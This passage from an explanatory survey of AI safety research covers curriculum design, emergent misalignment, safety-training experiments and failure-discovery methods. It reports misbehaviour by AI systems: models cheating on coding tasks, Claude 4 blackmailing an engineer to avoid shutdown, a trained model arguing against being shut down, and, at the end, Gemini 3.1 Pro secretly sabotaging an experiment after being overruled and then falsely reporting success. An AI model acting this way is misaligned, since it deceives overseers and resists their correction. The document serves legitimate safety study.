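Even where regret is the right quantity, the usual estimates may not track it. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, rose slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent had already mastered. Another, positive value loss, was only a little better at picking out levels where the agent could still improve. The researchers suspect that the agent predicted its own score poorly because it could see little of its surroundings.

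They proposed scoring levels by *learnability* instead. A level that the agent solves with probability p has learnability p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. With the default settings, their algorithm draws 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, trains for 50 updates on an even mix of these and new random levels, and then repeats.

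This simple method beat domain randomisation, replay and ACCEL in four test settings. The researchers ran each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then reran it on the ones where it did worst to reduce the effect of bad luck in the first run. They also found that regret works well where it can be calculated exactly, so the evidence counts against the estimates of regret rather than minimax regret itself.

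However, learnability can miss levels where a policy pursues the wrong goal. On levels where the cheese is not in the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner and never gets the cheese has a success rate of zero. The learnability of those levels is therefore zero, although the regret may be close to its maximum. A regret estimate based on past scores also misses these levels if the mouse has never found the cheese there. Some randomness in the mouse's movements would help, but the more consistently a policy pursues the wrong goal, the less likely either measure is to detect it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that learnability had not been studied as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

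Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve estimates of regret by adding a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next in the environment. They also favoured environments where training appears to improve performance in other environments. In mazes, their agents did at least as well after 10,000 updates as ACCEL's did after 20,000, and took about half as long to train.

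*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses environments that are rare and much harder than the rest. In its example, most random mazes contain a key and a door that the agent can ignore, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it predicted, but in a hard maze it mostly does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one success. The paper's estimate adds the reward so far to the agent's prediction for the rest of the episode, finds the moment when this total is highest, and compares that total with what followed. The estimated regret is high if the agent reached a good position and then wasted it.

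This worked better than existing estimates, but over-optimistic predictions could also give unsolvable mazes high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. As a result, the method again misses mazes that an agent never solves because it consistently pursues the wrong goal.

The problem was still open in May 2026, when *PACE* (2026) argued that existing methods either use signals only weakly related to learning progress or need estimates that are noisy and take a lot of computation. Most of this newer work measures progress by how many mazes or other tasks agents can complete. Agents with higher scores may also have learned the goal better, but the scores alone don't show that they have.

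### How far this has reached language models

The experiments behind the guarantees and the goal-misgeneralisation results used small agents in mazes and other simple simulations. Some recent work is closer to how people use language models. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) chooses the instruction and the environment together, because random pairs are often impossible to solve. For example, the agent may be told to open a red door in a room without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while those trained with robust replay or ACCEL did well. However, the instructions were in a formal language and the environments were grid worlds.

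Mitsides and colleagues had a language model write the environments and used learnability to select among them, but they trained a game-playing agent. The group DRO experiments on mathematics trained a language model, but they prioritised problems by difficulty instead of regret and did not test for goal misgeneralisation.

Samvelyan describes Rainbow Teaming, a method for language models that resembles ACCEL in some ways. It uses an evolutionary search to find varied prompts that elicit undesirable output. Meta used it to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. For failures that a model can always avoid, such as unauthorised deletions, the prompts that cause the most failures are also the ones with the highest regret. Developers would still need to score useful work, because a model could avoid every unauthorised deletion by refusing all requests.

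The time needed to estimate regret is another obstacle. An extra run in a small maze takes a fraction of a second, but a language-model agent may need hours for one task, and estimating its success rate takes several attempts.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are still hopeful that the approach will improve with scale, since more capable AI should be better at finding or creating the rare environments where a policy fails. In their experiments, stronger search and better regret estimates generally made agents more robust, which partly supports this. But the exact scores came from a maze-solving program, and a more capable teacher might not have an equivalent program for open-ended work.

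## How safety training of language models carries over to new settings

A language model can behave safely in conversation and still misbehave when it works through tools. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned in other ways as well. The researchers then gave them standard safety training on chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment then fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in *agentic* tests, where a model takes actions on its own over many steps.

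MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training helped. Developers can vary the system prompt, the tools or the user's request, change what they reward, or explain to the model why it should behave in a certain way. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of which of these changes matter.

### How bad behaviour spreads from narrow training

The cheating models are a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other settings. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned (further trained) finished models on examples of insecure code. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time in ordinary tests, but 65% when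 the prompts resembled its coding tasks.

Most real training data is harmless, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether mixing harmless examples with harmful ones prevents misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. This model seemed almost perfectly aligned, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt included an instruction to format them as Python strings.

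The researchers suggest that training can teach a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave when the prompt has certain features. Training on ordinary conversations can correct the general tendency without erasing the conditional one. This would also explain why chat-style safety training left so much misalignment in agentic tasks.

Harmless training worked better when it came after the bad training. With 10,000 harmless conversations added at the end, the rate under the Python prompt was only 0.41%, but that was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

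Developers can also use *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt says that the bad behaviour is allowed, so the model is less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% this way. However, the inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them.

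*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a way to predict how far misaligned behaviour will spread after harmful training. The method runs the original model on the planned training prompts and on a test prompt, then measures how far apart the model's internal activations are. In all twelve settings tested, prompts further from the training data were less likely to elicit misaligned behaviour after training. Developers could try the same measurement on safety training data to see which deployment conditions lie far from it, but the experiments covered only harmful training.

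Emergent misalignment doesn't always appear. When researchers repeated the reward-cheating experiment with open models in 2026, the models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misalignment varied between models and tests. Another team trained two open models on a more diverse set of coding tasks. They cheated often but scored near zero on tests of broader misalignment. Both models became misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on bad examples instead, so the training method may matter as well as the model.

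The cheating itself can also spread. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that carried exploits from one task to another and passed them on to models trained on their output. In one experiment, harmful and harmless prompts were written in different styles, and the models learned to rely on the style instead of on whether a prompt was harmful.

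### The gap in Claude's safety training

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own products. One test used a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for such behaviour: safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have had harmful side effects, or safety training might have left a gap. The researchers think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety data for Claude 4 was chats without tools, so in an agentic scenario the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

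In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

The researchers also point out that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, whereas it should have worsened if that training had caused the blackmail. The run used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it is good evidence that safety training did not reward blackmail, but weaker evidence about side effects from coding or other capability training.

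### Training on near-copies of the test

Anthropic first tried to reduce misbehaviour in its tests by training on similar scenarios. Researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. The transcripts totalled 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Averaged across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

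The researchers then improved the answers by generating them with system prompt instructions that encouraged openness and respect for rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it now reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

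A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number because the decision needs people who know the grid. It suggests letting the system act alone only where its actions do little harm and are easy to reverse.

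Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a 28-fold gain in efficiency, which matches a comparison with the 85-million-token set, but the advice data was about a tenth the size of the set that reached 3%.

The advice data also improved behaviour outside the three tests more than near-copies of the honeypots did. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, while the near-copies had brought no real improvement on held-out measures. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

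One likely reason is that the training scenarios are ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels. If every scenario contains a company, an AI with a goal and an obvious temptation, a model can do equally well by acting ethically in general or by learning to refuse the temptation in stories of this kind. Either policy would also pass a test built on the same pattern. Adding more honeypots wouldn't remove the ambiguity, just as adding more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end wouldn't.

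The advice data contains no scenarios that tempt Claude itself to misbehave. If training on it reduces blackmail, the model must have learned something that applies both to advising people and to acting on its own. A 1% blackmail rate after advice training is therefore better evidence of a general change than the same rate after honeypot training.

However, the advice data resembled the tests more in theme than in form. The process that generated it began with a description of the worrying behaviour, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers also compared many datasets by their scores on the three tests, so the tests served partly as a development set. Results from a test that played no part in these choices would be more convincing.

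### Tools that the model never uses

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the settings in their existing reinforcement-learning environments without changing the user's messages. These environments covered many subjects, but mostly had a harmful request in the user's message and little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful, so the model still only had to answer in conversation.

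Scores on the honeypot tests improved faster when the training mix included some of these environments. The paper's introduction says that this reduced misalignment "substantially", but the results section calls the improvement "small but significant", which is the safer description. The main comparison combines the new tools with the new system prompts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

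A possible explanation is that the old data contained an accidental correlation, because tools appeared with ordinary work such as coding but not with safety questions. A model could learn to be careful only when it had no tools. Adding tools to a harmful request breaks this correlation, as moving the coin in some levels did in CoinRun, and takes far less work than building a realistic agentic environment.

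Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they warn that other companies may get different results. They also say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agentic misalignment tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

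Emergent misalignment suggested that good behaviour might spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering.

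In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. A good answer includes a way to avoid the update or limit it to a few robots that are charging, along with what could still go wrong. Each conversation has its own scoring criteria like these.

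The researchers used the same amount of computing to train two models, one on standard reinforcement-learning data and the other on a mixture in which these conversations made up 5%. They compared the models on 53 evaluations designed independently of the training data, some public and some internal to OpenAI.

| | Result for the model with trait training |
|---|---|
| Evaluations with a better score | 44 of 53 |
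| Statistically significant improvements | 30 |
| Statistically significant declines | 3 |
| Average change | +9.1 percentage points |

Improvements included less deceptive use of tools, although the trait data did not train for good behaviour with tools. Scores in science, mathematics and programming did not fall.

The researchers tested whether the effect carried over to other subjects by training another model whose 5% came only from health conversations. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations, with one significant decline and an average gain of 11.3 points. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

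Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the standard model. But on requests that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The gains were smaller on the 16 evaluations that used real user data. They averaged 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The standard model may have had less room to improve on real data, or the trait-trained model may have recognised some of the artificial tests. The error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

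Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may be closer to the training than they look. A test of deception and a test of cheating in code may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty, which the training rewarded directly. The researchers think such shared tendencies are probably why the method works. They found some evidence for these tendencies by comparing OpenAI models, as those that scored well on one alignment evaluation tended to score well on others. However, the average correlation was only about 0.11, so a good result on one evaluation only weakly predicts a good result on another.

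### Variety of settings or teaching of principles

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results fit two explanations. One is that varied training settings stop a model from tying good behaviour to incidental features of its training, such as the absence of tools. The other is that a model generalises better if it learns the reasons for good behaviour, or a character that leads to it. Both could be true, but they suggest different priorities for a developer with limited time and data.

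*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the reasons a model is given for its preferences can affect how its training carries over to new settings. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. In one set, the reason was that the model valued affordable things, and in the other, that it valued American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

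The cheese conversations fit two possible values, just as the original CoinRun levels fit two possible goals. Li and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by telling the model the reason beforehand, without adding conversations.

The next table compares this experiment with those from Anthropic and OpenAI that come closest to changing one thing at a time.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
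|---|---|---|---|
| Unused tools | Users' requests | Tools and system prompts | Small but significant improvement |
| Better-reasoned answers | Kind of scenario, refusal to misbehave | Ethical reasoning in the answer | Misbehaviour of about 3% instead of 15% |
| Helpfulness reward | Trait conversations | Reward for general helpfulness instead of the traits | No significant improvement over standard training |
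| Health only | 95% of the training data | Health conversations replaced the other 5% | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations |
| Cheese | Fine-tuning conversations | Reasons in earlier documents | Different values in new domains |

The unused tools are the best evidence that variety helps, since the requests did not change. But variety is not enough. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations with a reward for helpfulness and a reward for beneficial traits, and only the second produced significant gains, on 7 of 10 evaluations.

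The health-only result shows that training doesn't have to cover many subjects. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of variety, because health conversations can still differ in the user's motives, the stakes and the trait they test. OpenAI's study also doesn't show that models need explicit reasons, because it rewarded answers that met the criteria without teaching the model why the criteria were right. Its results therefore support the idea of a general character more than the claim that explanations are essential.

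Li and colleagues compared explanations and coverage more directly. They expanded five rules for an AI's behaviour into two equally long versions, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other adding many detailed subrules. Both versions reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests compared with the bare rules. Explanations did more than subrules to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the other, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. The experiment varied the coverage of the rules, but not the variety of training environments.

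Some of the benefit of "reasons" may have a simpler cause. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to box its final answers to mathematics questions and checked whether it also boxed its answers in other subjects.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
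| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The irrelevant sentence produced about 60% of the improvement that the relevant one did, which the researchers cannot explain. The other irrelevant sentences all helped too, but less. A similar control that added text without adding ethical content would make it easier to interpret the fall from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's honeypot experiment.

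The content of the reasons still appears to matter. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models on advice about animals. When the training answers kept the same recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them, the models showed less concern for animal welfare in new situations. The method works for bad traits too. A model trained on answers explaining why its own continued operation mattered argued more strongly against being shut down.

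None of these experiments varies both the settings and the explanations. A direct test would train four models on equal amounts of data, with few or many kinds of setting and with or without explanations, and then compare them on a held-out set of agentic tasks. If explanations helped much more when there were few settings, developers could partly substitute them for variety in settings.

Theory doesn't yet establish how much variety in training is enough. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats training as a sample from a larger family of requirements, each with its own examples, error measure and acceptable error level. It examines how many of these a system must learn from before it does well on the rest. The answer depends on assumptions about how the requirements in training relate to the others, which developers would have to justify before using any resulting guarantee.

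### Mixed results from teaching with documents

If principles matter, developers might teach them through documents before a model learns to hold conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on articles, stories and other texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. With a large set that emphasised positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the test scenario isn't in the constitution.

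Li and colleagues found that documents worked best when combined with example conversations. They tested two open models on scenarios in which an email agent could leak company secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

| | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With far more training conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. In this case the documents may have only reduced the number of conversations needed, but both versions' results were so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish them.

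OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about AI behavior had limited effects in new settings. Researchers trained one model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, another on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly. On most conversational tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third model.

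The difference has several possible explanations. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices, while Anthropic's also discussed the principles behind Claude's behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. This explains at most part of the difference, because Anthropic's fall to 19% came after training on documents and general chat, without a dedicated set of safety conversations. In later training, OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, while Anthropic tested whether the effect lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

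Researchers have also tried the approach on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits worked, including in unfamiliar settings. This result supports using example conversations but doesn't resolve the disagreement about documents.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

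Further training can undo safety training, even if the new data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on general questions, with answers written by the original model. At the worst point, the version that had learned only from conversations had lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic tests, while the version that had also learned from documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one training run. Meanwhile, scores on a difficult science test recovered, so a developer who monitored only capabilities would have seen the extra training as a success.

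OpenAI's trait training held up fairly well against harmful fine-tuning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits.

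The improvements Anthropic got from training on documents lasted through further harmlessness training, but that training was itself likely to reduce misbehaviour. A harder test would be to follow safety training with a long period of reinforcement learning on coding and other agentic work, where cheating is sometimes rewarded. De la Fuente and Conmy call this an important next question. Until it is answered, developers who train in several stages need to repeat their safety tests after the final stage, both in conversation and with tools.

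## Stress-testing a trained model and describing where it fails

Safety tests usually measure how often a model fails, for example as a blackmail rate, but not what the failures have in common, which would help developers fix the problem. In *scenario discovery*, the third of the five steps in robust decision making, developers run the finished policy across an ensemble, label each case safe or unsafe, and use an algorithm to find a short rule that describes the unsafe cases.

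*Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery* (Steinmann, 2018) illustrates the idea with a bicycle-sharing company that wants at least 25% of its fleet in use. The rule might be that use falls below this level when the bikes are more than two years old on average, the fee is above €1.40 an hour and the temperature peaks above 30°C. The company could then cut its fees on hot days or replace old bikes. For an AI office assistant, the rule might be that it deletes the wrong files when a task takes more than 40 steps and the system prompt doesn't mention backups.

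The rule depends on how developers define a failure. Steinmann warns that a single threshold can lump together failures with different causes. For example, an assistant might delete a file because it misread the request or because a web page contained planted instructions, and a fix for one may not help with the other. Developers can label the two kinds of failure separately and search for a rule for each. If the policy behaves randomly, they also need to run it several times in each environment, since a single run may give the wrong label.

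### How PRIM works

Analysts most often use an algorithm called the *patient rule induction method*, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It describes failures with a box of parameter ranges, and it is called "patient" because it removes only a few cases at a time. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) set out the procedure in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*. When the cases of interest are failures, it runs as follows.

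1. Start with a box that contains every case.
2. For each parameter, try cutting off the cases with the lowest values, then try cutting off those with the highest. Each slice holds a fixed share of the cases in the box, typically 5%.
3. Make whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds only a few cases, such as 20.
5. Compare all the boxes produced along the way and choose one.

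With 30 parameters, the algorithm compares 60 possible cuts at each step. If each cut removes 5% of the remaining cases, 45 cuts leave about a tenth of the original cases.

Some versions then try enlarging the chosen box slightly, though this rarely changes much. Analysts look for a second group of failures by removing the cases in the first box and running the algorithm again on the rest.

Analysts compare the boxes by box coverage (the share of all failures that a box contains) and density (the share of a box's cases that are failures). Each cut lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, and usually raises density. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, adds a third measure, interpretability, which worsens as the number of boxes and restricted parameters grows. He notes that the three usually conflict and that no formula for combining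 them suits every purpose, so a person has to decide how to balance them.

### Choosing a looser box

The 882-case example from EMA Workbench shows why this choice matters. The data come from an energy study with nine uncertain inputs. PRIM's tightest box restricts six of these inputs and contains 45 of the 89 cases of interest, with no other cases.

| Box | Inputs restricted | Cases inside | Cases of interest inside | Density | Box coverage |
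|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | 6 | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Looser | 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Looser, with one restriction dropped | 3 | 95 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

To check the second box, the software repeated the search on ten resampled versions of the data. Three of the box's four restrictions appeared in all ten searches, and the fourth, on the cost of one type of biofuel, appeared in nine. In a separate test, the fourth restriction was not statistically significant, so the analyst dropped it. This added one case of interest and seven others to the box.

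If these were an AI system's failures, the third box would usually be the most useful. It is simple enough to remember, and a developer who blocked the system from operating there would prevent 68 of the 89 failures instead of 45, but would also block 27 safe cases. The tightest box would be better for someone who wants a reliable supply of failures to study.

PRIM found no useful description of the remaining 21 cases of interest. Its best second box had a density of only 0.35, below the required 0.8. (The guide calls this figure coverage, but no whole number of cases out of 21 gives 0.35.) In a safety test, these cases would be failures that developers know about but cannot yet predict.

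An alternative algorithm, CART, repeatedly splits the whole space in two. On the same data, it produced eight boxes. The two with the most cases of interest together had a coverage of 0.83 and a density of 0.57. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but may need so many boxes that people can't make sense of the result.

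### Unstable boxes and awkward shapes

PRIM can produce quite different boxes from two samples of the same system. Arzamasov and Böhm tested it on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid. The overlap between two boxes averaged 43% of the volume they covered together with 400 runs per sample, and 47% with 1,600. On functions where some inputs had no effect, the boxes from 400 runs restricted nearly three of those inputs on average.

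The reason is that PRIM judges each cut by very few cases. A 5% slice of 400 runs contains 20. If the true failure rate in that slice is 8%, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 20) ≈ 0.06,

or six percentage points. The algorithm can therefore easily cut the wrong slice, and every later cut starts from that mistake.

Arzamasov and Böhm propose first training a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the result of a run. The forest then labels 100,000 new points, and PRIM searches those. In one example, this reduced the typical error in a slice's failure rate from about 6 percentage points to 1.4. Across all the tests, the method did about as well with 400 real runs as PRIM alone did with 1,600. But on the electricity grid, the boxes it found from small samples were less consistent than those PRIM found alone.

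A 75% reduction would matter a great deal for language-model agents that take hours over one task. But the 100,000 labels are only predictions, and the forest may miss a small failing region that the 400 real runs never reached. As a complementary remedy, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* describes doing extra runs near the edges of a box, where its position is least certain.

A box also describes some sets of failures poorly. Whether a car can stop in time depends on the combination of its speed and the gap ahead, so the boundary between safe and unsafe cases runs diagonally across a graph of the two. Suppose the failures fill a right-angled triangle in one corner of the graph. Then, however much data we collect, a box that contains only failures can cover at most half of the triangle, and a box that contains the whole triangle is at most half failures.

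Analysts can rotate the axes before running PRIM, but Steinmann notes that each new axis may mix unrelated parameters, which makes the rule harder to understand. It is often better to add a meaningful combination, such as the time left before a collision, to the list of parameters. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) did something similar for a computer network, and one of the seven resulting rules limited a sum of several inputs. An expert on the network said he could not have formulated that rule from his own knowledge and existing tests.

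Boxes also ignore the order of events. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead describes failures with logical expressions about time, which people can still read. The paper demonstrates this in two scenarios, a car turning left across traffic and a pedestrian at a crossing.

### Rules for a trained network

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, used a related method on three neural networks that monitor drivers' faces. They sorted real photographs that the networks got wrong into 31 clusters, according to which parts of the network had influenced the answer. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm searched for simulated faces that produced a similar pattern, including some that the network got right. A rule-learning program then compared the failures with the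 successes. A typical rule might be that the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees.

The researchers then tested each rule on 500 new simulated images that matched it. One of the two networks that estimate head position was right on 87.0% of random images, but its accuracy on images that matched a rule ranged from 6.2% to 79.8%, depending on the rule. Across the three networks, accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 rules. The rule at 79.8% is barely worth acting on, but the one at 6.2% describes a condition in which the network almost always fails. Telling such rules apart requires new cases, because a rule tends to look better on the cases it was fitted to.

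Five of the 31 clusters never got a rule. The researchers suspect that the errors in one of these clusters were caused by jewellery, which their simulator could not draw. The photographs still showed that something was wrong, which a test using only simulated faces would have missed.

Engineers have also applied decision trees to reinforcement-learning agents. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) produces accurate rules describing the episodes in which agents failed, but acknowledges that these rules are not enough to assess the risk of deploying an agent.

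### Searching for failures directly

If a policy fails in one environment in 100,000, an ensemble of a few thousand environments will probably contain no failures to describe. *Directed search* uses the results of earlier tests to choose environments where the policy is more likely to fail, as the genetic algorithm did in its search for counterexamples in the tax and subsidy study.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the tested system fail. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's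 position.

At each moment the adversary's reward is log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the error a under an assumed model of the sensors. Implausible errors therefore cost it more. If the episode ends without a collision, it receives a further penalty of

−(k + c · d),

where d is the shortest distance between the vehicles and k and c are constants. A near miss costs less than a wide one, so the adversary can improve before it has caused any collisions.

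The researchers compared this method with random errors and with a second directed method. The second method repeatedly keeps the 30% of error patterns that bring the vehicles closest together and trains a generative model to produce more like them.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
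| Generative model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Each directed method also used 1,000 training runs before the test, so the true difference in effort is smaller than it appears in the table. The difference is still large, because adaptive stress testing also caused collisions in most of its training runs.

The generative model found more varied collisions than the method it was compared with, which kept finding variations of one kind. The errors that caused these more varied collisions were also much more probable under the sensor model. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses the lack of variety in driving tests by varying both the starting conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, then removing duplicate failures and grouping the rest.

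The failures also depended on the search method. Leftward errors alone would have caused the collision, but the adversary first pushed the truck's estimate to the right, which Warner and colleagues regard as a weakness of reinforcement learning. They also judged that four of the generative model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, so a developer would be wrong to label all nine as planning failures.

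None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would crash on a road. During tuning, changing only the learning rate of adaptive stress testing moved the collision rate between 3% and 96%. Developers can correct for directed search by giving less weight to conditions that it sampled too often, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does for a braking system. But this requires knowing how often each condition occurs in deployment, which nobody knows under deep uncertainty.

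The results of a directed search are also a poor input for PRIM. If 94.6% of cases are failures, almost any box will have a high density of failures, and the algorithm has few safe cases to compare the failures with. A better approach is to use directed search to find a failure, then sample evenly around it and run PRIM on that sample.

### Language models that audit other models

Developers use a similar search on language models. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, an *auditor* model simulates a user and the results of any tools, and the model under test responds. A third model, the *judge*, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Each conversation starts from a *seed*, a written description of a scenario. People read the transcripts and revise the seeds, so they direct part of the search.

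In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious failures, then reran some of the scenarios they found. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment. In the main transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded.

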